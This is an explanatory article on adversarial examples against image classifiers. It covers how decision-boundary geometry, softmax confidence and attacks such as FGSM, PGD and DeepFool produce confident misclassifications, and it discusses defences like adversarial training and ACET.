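# Confident misclassification and the geometry of decision boundaries in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

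## Decision regions, confidence and perturbation budgets

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", along with a number between 0 and 1 called its confidence. People tend to read this number as the chance that the label is right. Modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs, but a small computed change to a photograph, often too small for a person to see, can make the same network return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that computes it an attack. Many of the resulting errors are confident misclassifications, which are wrong labels given with high confidence. These are a problem because people would naturally check the confidence before trusting an answer.

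### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital colour image is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue intensity of every pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, a colour image has 150,528 numbers. If each number is treated as a coordinate, the image is a single point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers in the list, and altering the image moves the point. Researchers usually rescale intensities to run from 0 to 1, so all valid images sit inside a cube with sides of length 1.

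For an image $x$ the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the label is the class with the highest logit. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, describe the result as a partition of the space. The decision region of class $i$ is the set of all points where $i$ has the highest logit. To find where it meets the region of a neighbouring class $j$, take the difference

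$$F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x).$$

The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of points where $F(x) = 0$ and no third class scores higher. The classifier assigns a label to every point in the cube, even television static, because its list of classes has no entry for "none of these".

The distance from a photograph to the boundary is the length of the shortest move that changes its label, and Fawzi and colleagues point out that this move meets the boundary at a right angle. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that random noise has to be very strong to change a typical network's answer, whereas for virtually any image a tiny step in some directions is enough. The boundary is therefore far away in most directions and very close in a few, and an attack is a way of finding those close directions.

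### From logits to confidence

Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

Confidence is the largest softmax probability. Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits (4, 2, 0). Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, so the confidence is 54.6/63.0, or about 0.87.

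Doubling the weights and offsets in the network's last layer doubles every logit for every image. The logits (4, 2, 0) become (8, 4, 0), the exponentials become about 2,981, 54.6 and 1, and the confidence rises to about 0.98. The function $F$ becomes $2F$, which is zero at exactly the same points, so no boundary moves, no image changes label, and every image is as far from the nearest error as before. Multiplying the original logits by ten also leaves the boundaries unchanged, but the confidence then differs from 1 only in the ninth decimal place.

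Confidence depends on the gap between logits, so it does not measure distance to the boundary. With two classes, the winning class has confidence $1/(1+e^{-F})$, where $F$ is the logit gap, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. The distance from the boundary at which $F$ reaches 4.6 depends on how steeply $F$ rises, and it can be very short if $F$ is steep enough. Within one network, points farther from the boundary may still have higher confidence on average, but the softmax formula does not guarantee this.

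At a decision boundary, the two highest logits are equal, so their softmax probabilities are also equal and neither can exceed 0.5. A confidence above 0.5 therefore means that the image is not exactly on a boundary, but it does not show how far away the boundary is.

### Norms, budgets and the two searches

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, and a norm measures how large the perturbation is. The two common choices are

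$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \delta_k^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|.$$

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single intensity. A perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm.

The most common budget is an l-infinity change of 8/255, about 0.031. Image files usually store each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attack move every intensity up or down by up to eight steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted it for a public leaderboard of networks built to withstand attack, with 4/255 for ImageNet and a separate l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR images. There is no simple conversion between budgets in different norms. For example, a CIFAR perturbation that changes every intensity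 by the full 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

These limits are conventions, meant to keep the true label the same throughout the allowed set. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detection software can spot nearly all the images that the leaderboard's standard attack produces at that size. This is a fair objection if the question is whether a real attacker would get past a filter, but it has less force for locating the decision boundaries, because the wrong region is within 8/255 of the photograph whether or not a detector would flag the altered image. The convention has lasted, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still trains and tests its CIFAR networks at 8/255.

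Most work on this subject also assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how to change each intensity to raise the wrong logit and lower the right one. Few real attackers know this much, but it makes sense to use all the available information when the goal is to find out which errors exist.

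Given a norm, there are two natural things to search for. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

where $y$ is the correct label. A fixed-budget attack accepts any change within the budget and looks for the worst error it can find there:

$$\max_\delta L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

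Here $L$ is the loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which grows as the correct class's share $p_y$ shrinks. Both searches must also keep $x+\delta$ inside the cube of valid images.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, treats minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks as different answers to one trade-off, in which higher confidence in the wrong class tends to require a larger perturbation. A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, where no class can have much more than half of the probability, so the errors it produces have low confidence by design. A fixed-budget attack continues into the wrong region as far as the budget allows. If an experiment finds that adversarial examples have low confidence, the first thing to check is which type of attack produced them.

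### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The best-known defence puts the fixed-budget search inside training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner part attacks each training image, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the network labels the attacked image correctly. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the attack, which takes a step along the sign of the gradient, returns the image to the allowed set if it has left, and repeats. The training is meant to push the decision boundary out of the whole box of allowed changes around each training image, which requires a more complicated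 boundary than separating the images themselves. Accordingly, they found that small networks could fail to learn anything useful when trained this way.

Robust accuracy, the share of test images that keep their correct label under every change within the budget, measures how well such a defence works. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound, because the attack may miss changes that would cause an error. The bound can be loose when the search is short. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2017 network kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

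For years, weak attacks made models look more robust than they were. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested more than 50 published models with a combination of four attacks, now known as AutoAttack, and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one, often by more than 10%. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving, for some images, that no change within the budget alters the label. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, this certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under AutoAttack.

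Newer models have surpassed the 45.8%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attack still overturns correct answers on about 18 of every 100 test images. Bunzel also reports that the robust models are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

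### Confidence as a safety signal

Because errors lie this close to ordinary photographs and no defence removes them, someone who deploys a classifier would like a warning when an answer is wrong. Confidence is the obvious candidate because the network already computes it. The user can set a threshold, accept answers above it, and reject the rest or send them to a person. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the examples of a diagnostic network that passes uncertain cases to doctors and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence.

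Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested the simplest version of the idea, now called the maximum-softmax baseline, which uses the confidence itself as the score for separating right answers from wrong ones. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Their results include MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

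| Test images | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Wrong answers tend to rank below right ones (third column), so a well-placed threshold catches many of them. But wrong answers on CIFAR-10 still had an average confidence of 80% (fourth column), so reading confidence as the probability of being correct would be badly misleading. The digit classifier's mean confidence on random noise was 91%. The baseline still distinguished noise from digits fairly well (an AUROC of 90%), but only because real digits usually scored even higher.

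*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat. For detecting images unlike the training data in large collections, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) got better results by using the highest logit directly, without the softmax.

Ranking is one requirement. Another is that the numbers mean what they appear to mean, so that of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Guo and colleagues measured the shortfall with the expected calibration error. They sorted $n$ test images by confidence into $M = 15$ bins of equal width, and compared the accuracy and the mean confidence within each bin $B_m$:

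$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|.$$

Suppose 800 of 1,000 images fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.93, and the other 200 fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.62 and accuracy 0.52. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, and their average, weighted by the number of images in each bin, is 0.06.

By this measure, a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an error of 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence. Guo and colleagues cut it to 1.26% by temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ fitted on held-out images. Setting $T = 2$ reverses the doubling example. The logits (8, 4, 0) return to (4, 2, 0) and the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.87, while every label stays the same. Temperature scaling can therefore make a badly calibrated network well calibrated without changing which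 images are adversarial examples.

Overconfidence is also no longer as universal as it seemed in 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer designs such as ConvNeXt are underconfident on ImageNet, with a calibration error of 0.094 that temperature scaling lowers to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, however, recalibration worsened the calibration of EVA, one of the newer networks. Croce and colleagues had already found that adversarially trained networks are markedly underconfident. For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering usually worsens the calibration of the maximum softmax probability.

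All of these calibration figures are averages over images that were not selected to cause errors. An attacker can search for points where the classifier's label is wrong and its confidence exceeds the threshold. Many such points could exist around every photograph without affecting the calibration error on an ordinary test set, because the test set contains none of them.

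## The panda and the noise images: why the errors are confident

### The 2013 discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a network give an image $x$ some chosen wrong label $l$. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the chosen label:

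$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and tuned the weight $c$ by a line search, requiring that $x+r$ take the label $l$. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. They published photographs that AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network, labelled "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 per intensity, less than two of the 255 steps.

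Random changes did far less damage than computed ones. On MNIST, computed changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still got 51% of them right.

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network could label new photographs well and still have an error right next to each one. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets", so improbable that a test set never contains one, but spread densely through the space, like the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy with a rule that classifies numbers as positive or negative and is wrong only for the rational ones. A number drawn at random is almost certainly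 irrational, so the rule passes any random test, even though every number has errors arbitrarily close to it.

The analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. It also fits poorly with another of the 2013 results. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network, with the changes enlarged to a size of 0.1, fooled the second network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Pockets that arose by accident in one training run should not reappear in the same places in another. Later measurements of the boundary also count against isolated pockets.

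### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed nearly the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. If so, an attacker does not need a long search. Close to the image $x$, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the change:

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \sum_k g_k \delta_k, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x,y).$$

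When no $\delta_k$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the sum is largest if every intensity moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient entry. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The attack takes one gradient computation. To reach a chosen wrong label $t$, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of $L(x,t)$ instead, as described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method is designed for speed rather than the smallest possible change, and that several smaller steps work better. The formula is still in use and appears unchanged in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

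The best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then changed every pixel intensity by 0.007 on the network's input scale. This corresponds to one step in an 8-bit image file, or an eighth of the usual 8/255 budget. The picture looked the same, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

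A single picture could be a fluke, so error rates over whole test sets matter more. The maxout networks in the table below are deep networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Network | Test images | $\varepsilon$ | Error rate under attack | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
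| Maxout, adversarially trained | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These budgets are large. A change of 0.25 is visible on a digit, though people can still read the digit easily because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. Preprocessing rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so the 0.1 is not directly comparable with 8/255.

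The last row describes a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds only to inputs near a stored centre and its output fades with distance. The attack fooled this network more than half the time, but the network's confidence dropped from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on the mistakes. Its confidence can fall below 10%, the minimum for a ten-class softmax, because it computes a separate probability for each class. Confident errors are therefore not inevitable. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the training data well.

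### Many small changes adding up

Suppose that a logit is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet-sized picture, and that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves each intensity in whichever direction lowers the logit. All the small effects then add up, and the logit moves by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 47.$$

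If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.12.$$

The two perturbations are the same size in every pixel, but one has nearly 400 times the effect of the other. In general, with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the computed shift is $\varepsilon m n$. It grows in proportion to $n$, while the largest change to any single input stays at $\varepsilon$.

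A budget of one step, as in the panda picture, would shift this imaginary logit by 5.9. For comparison, if we treat "panda" and "anything else" as two classes, a confidence of 57.7% corresponds to a logit gap of 0.31 in favour of panda. Once gibbon has 99.3%, panda has at most 0.7%, a gap of about −4.95, so the attack moved the gap by at least 5.3. The weight of 0.01 is made up, but the example shows that quite small weights are enough.

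This also explains why the errors are confident. If the logit gap falls at a constant rate along the attack direction, it reaches zero at the boundary and keeps falling beyond it. An attack that uses its full perturbation budget therefore ends up well inside the wrong region, where the wrong class's logit is much higher than the correct one's and the confidence is high.

Goodfellow and colleagues had some direct evidence that real networks behave this way. When they moved a digit along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network, the curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong labels covered long unbroken stretches. They also found that when a deep maxout network and a shallow linear one both misclassified the same adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and an RBF network.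 This suggests that the deep network had learned something close to what the linear one had learned.

But the linear explanation has limits. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites an ImageNet experiment in which the single-step attack caused an error rate of roughly 63–69% for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 intensity steps. If the loss were linear over that range, a sixteenfold increase in the budget should have caused many more errors.

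### Can a linear classifier be safe?

Tanay and Griffin objected that the argument accounts for how far the score moves but not for how large it was to begin with. The score of the clean image is also a sum over all $n$ inputs. If it also grows in proportion to $n$, adding inputs does not make the classifier easier to fool.

They checked this with two linear support vector machines (SVMs) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A linear SVM separates two classes with the flat boundary that has the widest margin. One was trained on the original 28 × 28 images and the other on versions enlarged to 200 × 200, which have about 51 times as many pixels. Both misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Fooling either one on 99% of the test digits took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier noticeably easier to fool.

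They also invented two classes of 100 × 100 images for which a linear classifier is not vulnerable at all. The left half of every image is random static. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the static and to give every pixel on the right the same weight. Its score is in effect

$$F(x) = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{right half}} (x_k - 0.5),$$

which is −2,500 for a black image and +2,500 for a white one. A perturbation of 8/255 moves it by 5,000 × 8/255, or about 157, which is nowhere near enough. The label changes only when the right half has turned mid-grey, and at that point a person would not know which class to choose either.

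A small variation on this example shows what the linear explanation leaves out. Every pixel in the static now has a weight of +20 or −20, with the signs picked at random and then fixed. The static therefore adds a random amount to the score, with a standard deviation of about 408. The clean scores are still about six standard deviations from zero, so the new classifier mislabels fewer than one ordinary image in a billion. But an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255 can move the score by about 3,200 (allowing for pixels that reach the edge of the valid range), which flips the labels of about 97% of images. Nearly all of this movement comes from changes to the static, which a person would ignore.

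Both classifiers are linear, take 10,000 inputs and label ordinary images almost perfectly, but only the second is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that linearity is not sufficient for vulnerability. This does not refute Goodfellow and colleagues, who claimed only that a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

The second classifier differs in putting large weights on a direction in which the images hardly vary. Their standard deviation along that direction is only 0.29, while the two class centres are about 71 apart along the direction that separates them. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. A boundary can cross the data in the right place but tilt so far that it passes close to every image, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. In one of their calculations, the data's variance along the tilting direction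 is a millionth of its variance along the other direction. Turning the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the label of only 0.2% of the images.

They found that overfitting can produce such a tilt. They replaced 5% of the images in the static example with pure noise, so that no sensible boundary could separate the training set perfectly. An SVM forced to separate it anyway learned a boundary tilted 97% of a right angle from the sensible one, as far as the ±20 weights tilt it. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every training image, the tilt was about 3% of a right angle.

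Overfitting is a less certain explanation for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin proposed it as a hypothesis and admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively. Overfitting to one training set also does not easily explain why adversarial examples fool networks trained on different images. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. The tilting and linearity accounts seem to explain different things. Tilting explains why the boundary is so close to the data, and near-linear behaviour explains why a small step can go well past it.

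### Confident labels for pictures of nothing

The panda attack starts from a real photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, instead searched for any image that a network would label with high confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of images and kept those with the highest confidence for each class. One version changed pixels independently and produced static. The other evolved small formulas that compute a colour from a pixel's position, which produced regular patterns such as stripes and repeated shapes.

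On MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more. The regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Many contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". A third method, following the gradient from a nearly blank image, also reached 99.99%.

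Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. They did this 15 times in a row on MNIST, and each time the evolutionary algorithm found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. The method worked better on ImageNet, where a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

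Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise often produces confident errors without any search. They fed Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and the network assigned some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the samples, with a mean confidence of 92.8% on those. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 93.4% and 84.4%. The RBF network never assigned any class a probability above 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so many of its values fell outside the valid range from 0 to 1, far from any training image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear models make more extreme predictions the farther an input is from the data.

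### What happens along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned this idea into a theorem. A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs with a linear output layer is piecewise linear. In other words, it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region it computes each logit by a fixed linear formula (a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset).

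As $\alpha$ grows, the points $\alpha x$ move away from the origin along a straight ray through the input $x$. The regions are convex, so the ray never re-enters one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. From then on the logits are $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are that region's weights and offset for class $k$. The logit of the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1.

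A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to see this:

$$f_1(z) = \text{ReLU}(z_1), \qquad f_2(z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_2 - 3).$$

Along the direction (1, 1), the gap $f_1 - f_2$ is $\alpha$ up to $\alpha = 3$, where class 1 has confidence 0.95. After that, the gap is $6 - \alpha$, so the path crosses the decision boundary at $\alpha = 6$ and the prediction changes to class 2. The confidence in class 2 is 0.99 at $\alpha = 10.6$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 16$, and it keeps rising as $\alpha$ increases.

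The theorem holds for "almost any" $x$, and it requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. The same small network shows why both qualifications are needed. Along the direction (2, 1), the two logits eventually grow at the same rate, so the gap between them stays at 6 and the confidence never exceeds 0.998. Such ties occur only in isolated directions. Along (−1, −1), both logits stay at zero and the confidence stays at 0.5, because both classes have the same weights (all zero) in that region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights very unlikely in a normally trained network, and where they do occur, the theorem fails only for that region.

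The result applies to networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLUs, and max and average pooling. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by $T$ only makes the gap between them grow $T$ times more slowly.

The theorem assumes that inputs can be scaled without limit, but valid images stay inside the cube. To test how much scaling is needed, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by growing factors until an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, and the networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them. The theorem does not guarantee high confidence inside the cube, but the problem evidently exists there too.

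### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing how the network was trained. They made half of each training batch out of smoothed noise images and penalised the network for being confident about them. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), uses PGD to search within 0.3 of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and applies the penalty there. The table gives the mean confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

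| Test images | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise, attacked to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked to cause errors | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence, so ACET almost completely eliminated overconfidence on noise, even under attack. It did not hurt accuracy (8.44% test error, against 8.87% for ordinary training). The simpler penalty failed once an attacker could adjust the noise. Neither method made any difference on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which show objects outside the network's ten classes.

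ACET also did not remove the effect the theorem predicts. When Hein and colleagues scaled noise images far enough, the ACET network for CIFAR-10 still reached 99.9% confidence, but at a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1. After clipping, only 3.4% of the images had confidence above 95%.

The last row of the table covers real photographs changed by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit. For the ordinary network, using confidence to tell clean photographs from attacked ones gave an AUROC of 0.034, far worse than guessing, because the attacked images nearly always had higher confidence. ACET raised the AUROC to 0.512, about the same as guessing.

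The panda belongs with that last row because it was one intensity step away from a real photograph, so a theorem about what happens far out along a ray does not apply to it. Its confident label depended on how close the boundary was and how steeply the logits changed nearby. The confidence on scaled noise comes from the distance travelled, and it would rise even if the logits changed slowly. Near-linear behaviour contributes to both errors, but fixing one does not fix the other. ACET brought confidence on attacked noise close to the minimum but left it at 0.633 on attacked photographs. Conversely, *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) examined MNIST networks adversarially trained with PGD and found that gradient ascent could still turn random noise into unrecognisable images that the networks labelled as digits with about 99.99% confidence.

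## Finding the nearest misclassified image: DeepFool and its successors

The fast gradient sign method changes every intensity by an amount fixed in advance, so it can stop short of the decision boundary or go far past it. An attack meant to measure the distance to the boundary has to adjust how far it moves the image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates the length of each step from the logits and their gradient.

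### DeepFool's step

Take two classes, and let $F$ be the gap between their logits, positive at the photograph $x$. If $F$ were exactly linear, a move $r$ would change it to $F(x) + \nabla F \cdot r$. The gap falls fastest directly against the gradient, at a rate of $|\nabla F|$ per unit of distance, so the shortest move that brings it to zero has length $F(x)/|\nabla F|$:

$$r = -\frac{F(x)}{|\nabla F(x)|^2}\,\nabla F(x).$$

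Suppose $F = 10$ and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Then $r = -10 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-1.2, -1.6)$, a step of length 2. This step reduces the gap to 10 − 3.6 − 6.4 = 0.

A real network is only approximately linear, so this step usually misses the boundary. DeepFool recomputes $F$ and its gradient at the new point, takes another step, and repeats until the label changes. In one dimension this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, if $F(z) = z^2 - 1$ and the starting point is $z = 3$, the steps lead to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.008, all short of the boundary at 1. DeepFool therefore lengthens the final perturbation by 2%, which takes the point in this example to 0.97, just inside the wrong region. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the method can also be read as gradient descent with an adaptive step size. DeepFool usually needed fewer than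 three iterations to fool a network.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the gap and the gradient for every wrong class $k$ and steps towards the class whose linearised boundary is nearest:

$$\hat{l} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \frac{|f_k(x) - f_y(x)|}{|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_y(x)|}.$$

Here $y$ is the label that the network gives the original photograph. The class with the nearest boundary may not have the second-highest logit. If the logit for "truck" is 4 below the top logit and the gap closes at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, the "truck" boundary is 0.8 away. If the logit for "dog" is 6 below but its gap closes at a rate of 10, the "dog" boundary is 0.6 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward "dog".

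For the l-infinity norm, the step becomes $-F \, \text{sign}(\nabla F)/\|\nabla F\|_1$, where $\|\nabla F\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This is a fast gradient sign step with a separate $\varepsilon$ calculated for each image. In the example with gradient (3, 4), both intensities move by 10/7, or about 1.43.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the two earlier attacks by the average length of their perturbations relative to the length of the image. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations were 0.19% of the image's length and the fast gradient sign method's were 4.7%. Part of this difference arises because the sign method used one perturbation size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about as long as those of the 2013 L-BFGS search (2.3% and 2.4%), but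 DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image instead of more than 50.

An inaccurate attack can also lead to wrong conclusions about a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign examples and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The benefit looked larger with the sign method than with DeepFool, and the sign method did not detect an initial loss of robustness.

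### Reaching the boundary at the wrong place

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that this need not be the nearest one. A small change to the example shows how it can go wrong. Let $(u, v)$ be the changes to the two intensities, and let

$$F(u, v) = (10 + 3u + 4v)\,e^{-0.3u}.$$

The exponential factor is always positive, so the boundary is still the line $10 + 3u + 4v = 0$, at distance 2 from the photograph. But the factor changes the gradient at the photograph from (3, 4) to (0, 4). DeepFool now steps to (0, −2.5), which lies exactly on the boundary, and stops there with a perturbation 25% longer than necessary.

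The shortest perturbation has to meet the boundary at a right angle. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations for this by computing the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which is 1 when the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. The cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, two larger CIFAR-10 networks. DeepFool also went too far along its chosen direction. Many of its perturbations still fooled ResNet-18 when shortened to about 90% of their length.

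Their correction, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient $w$ of the logit gap at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot w}{|w|^2}\, w.$$

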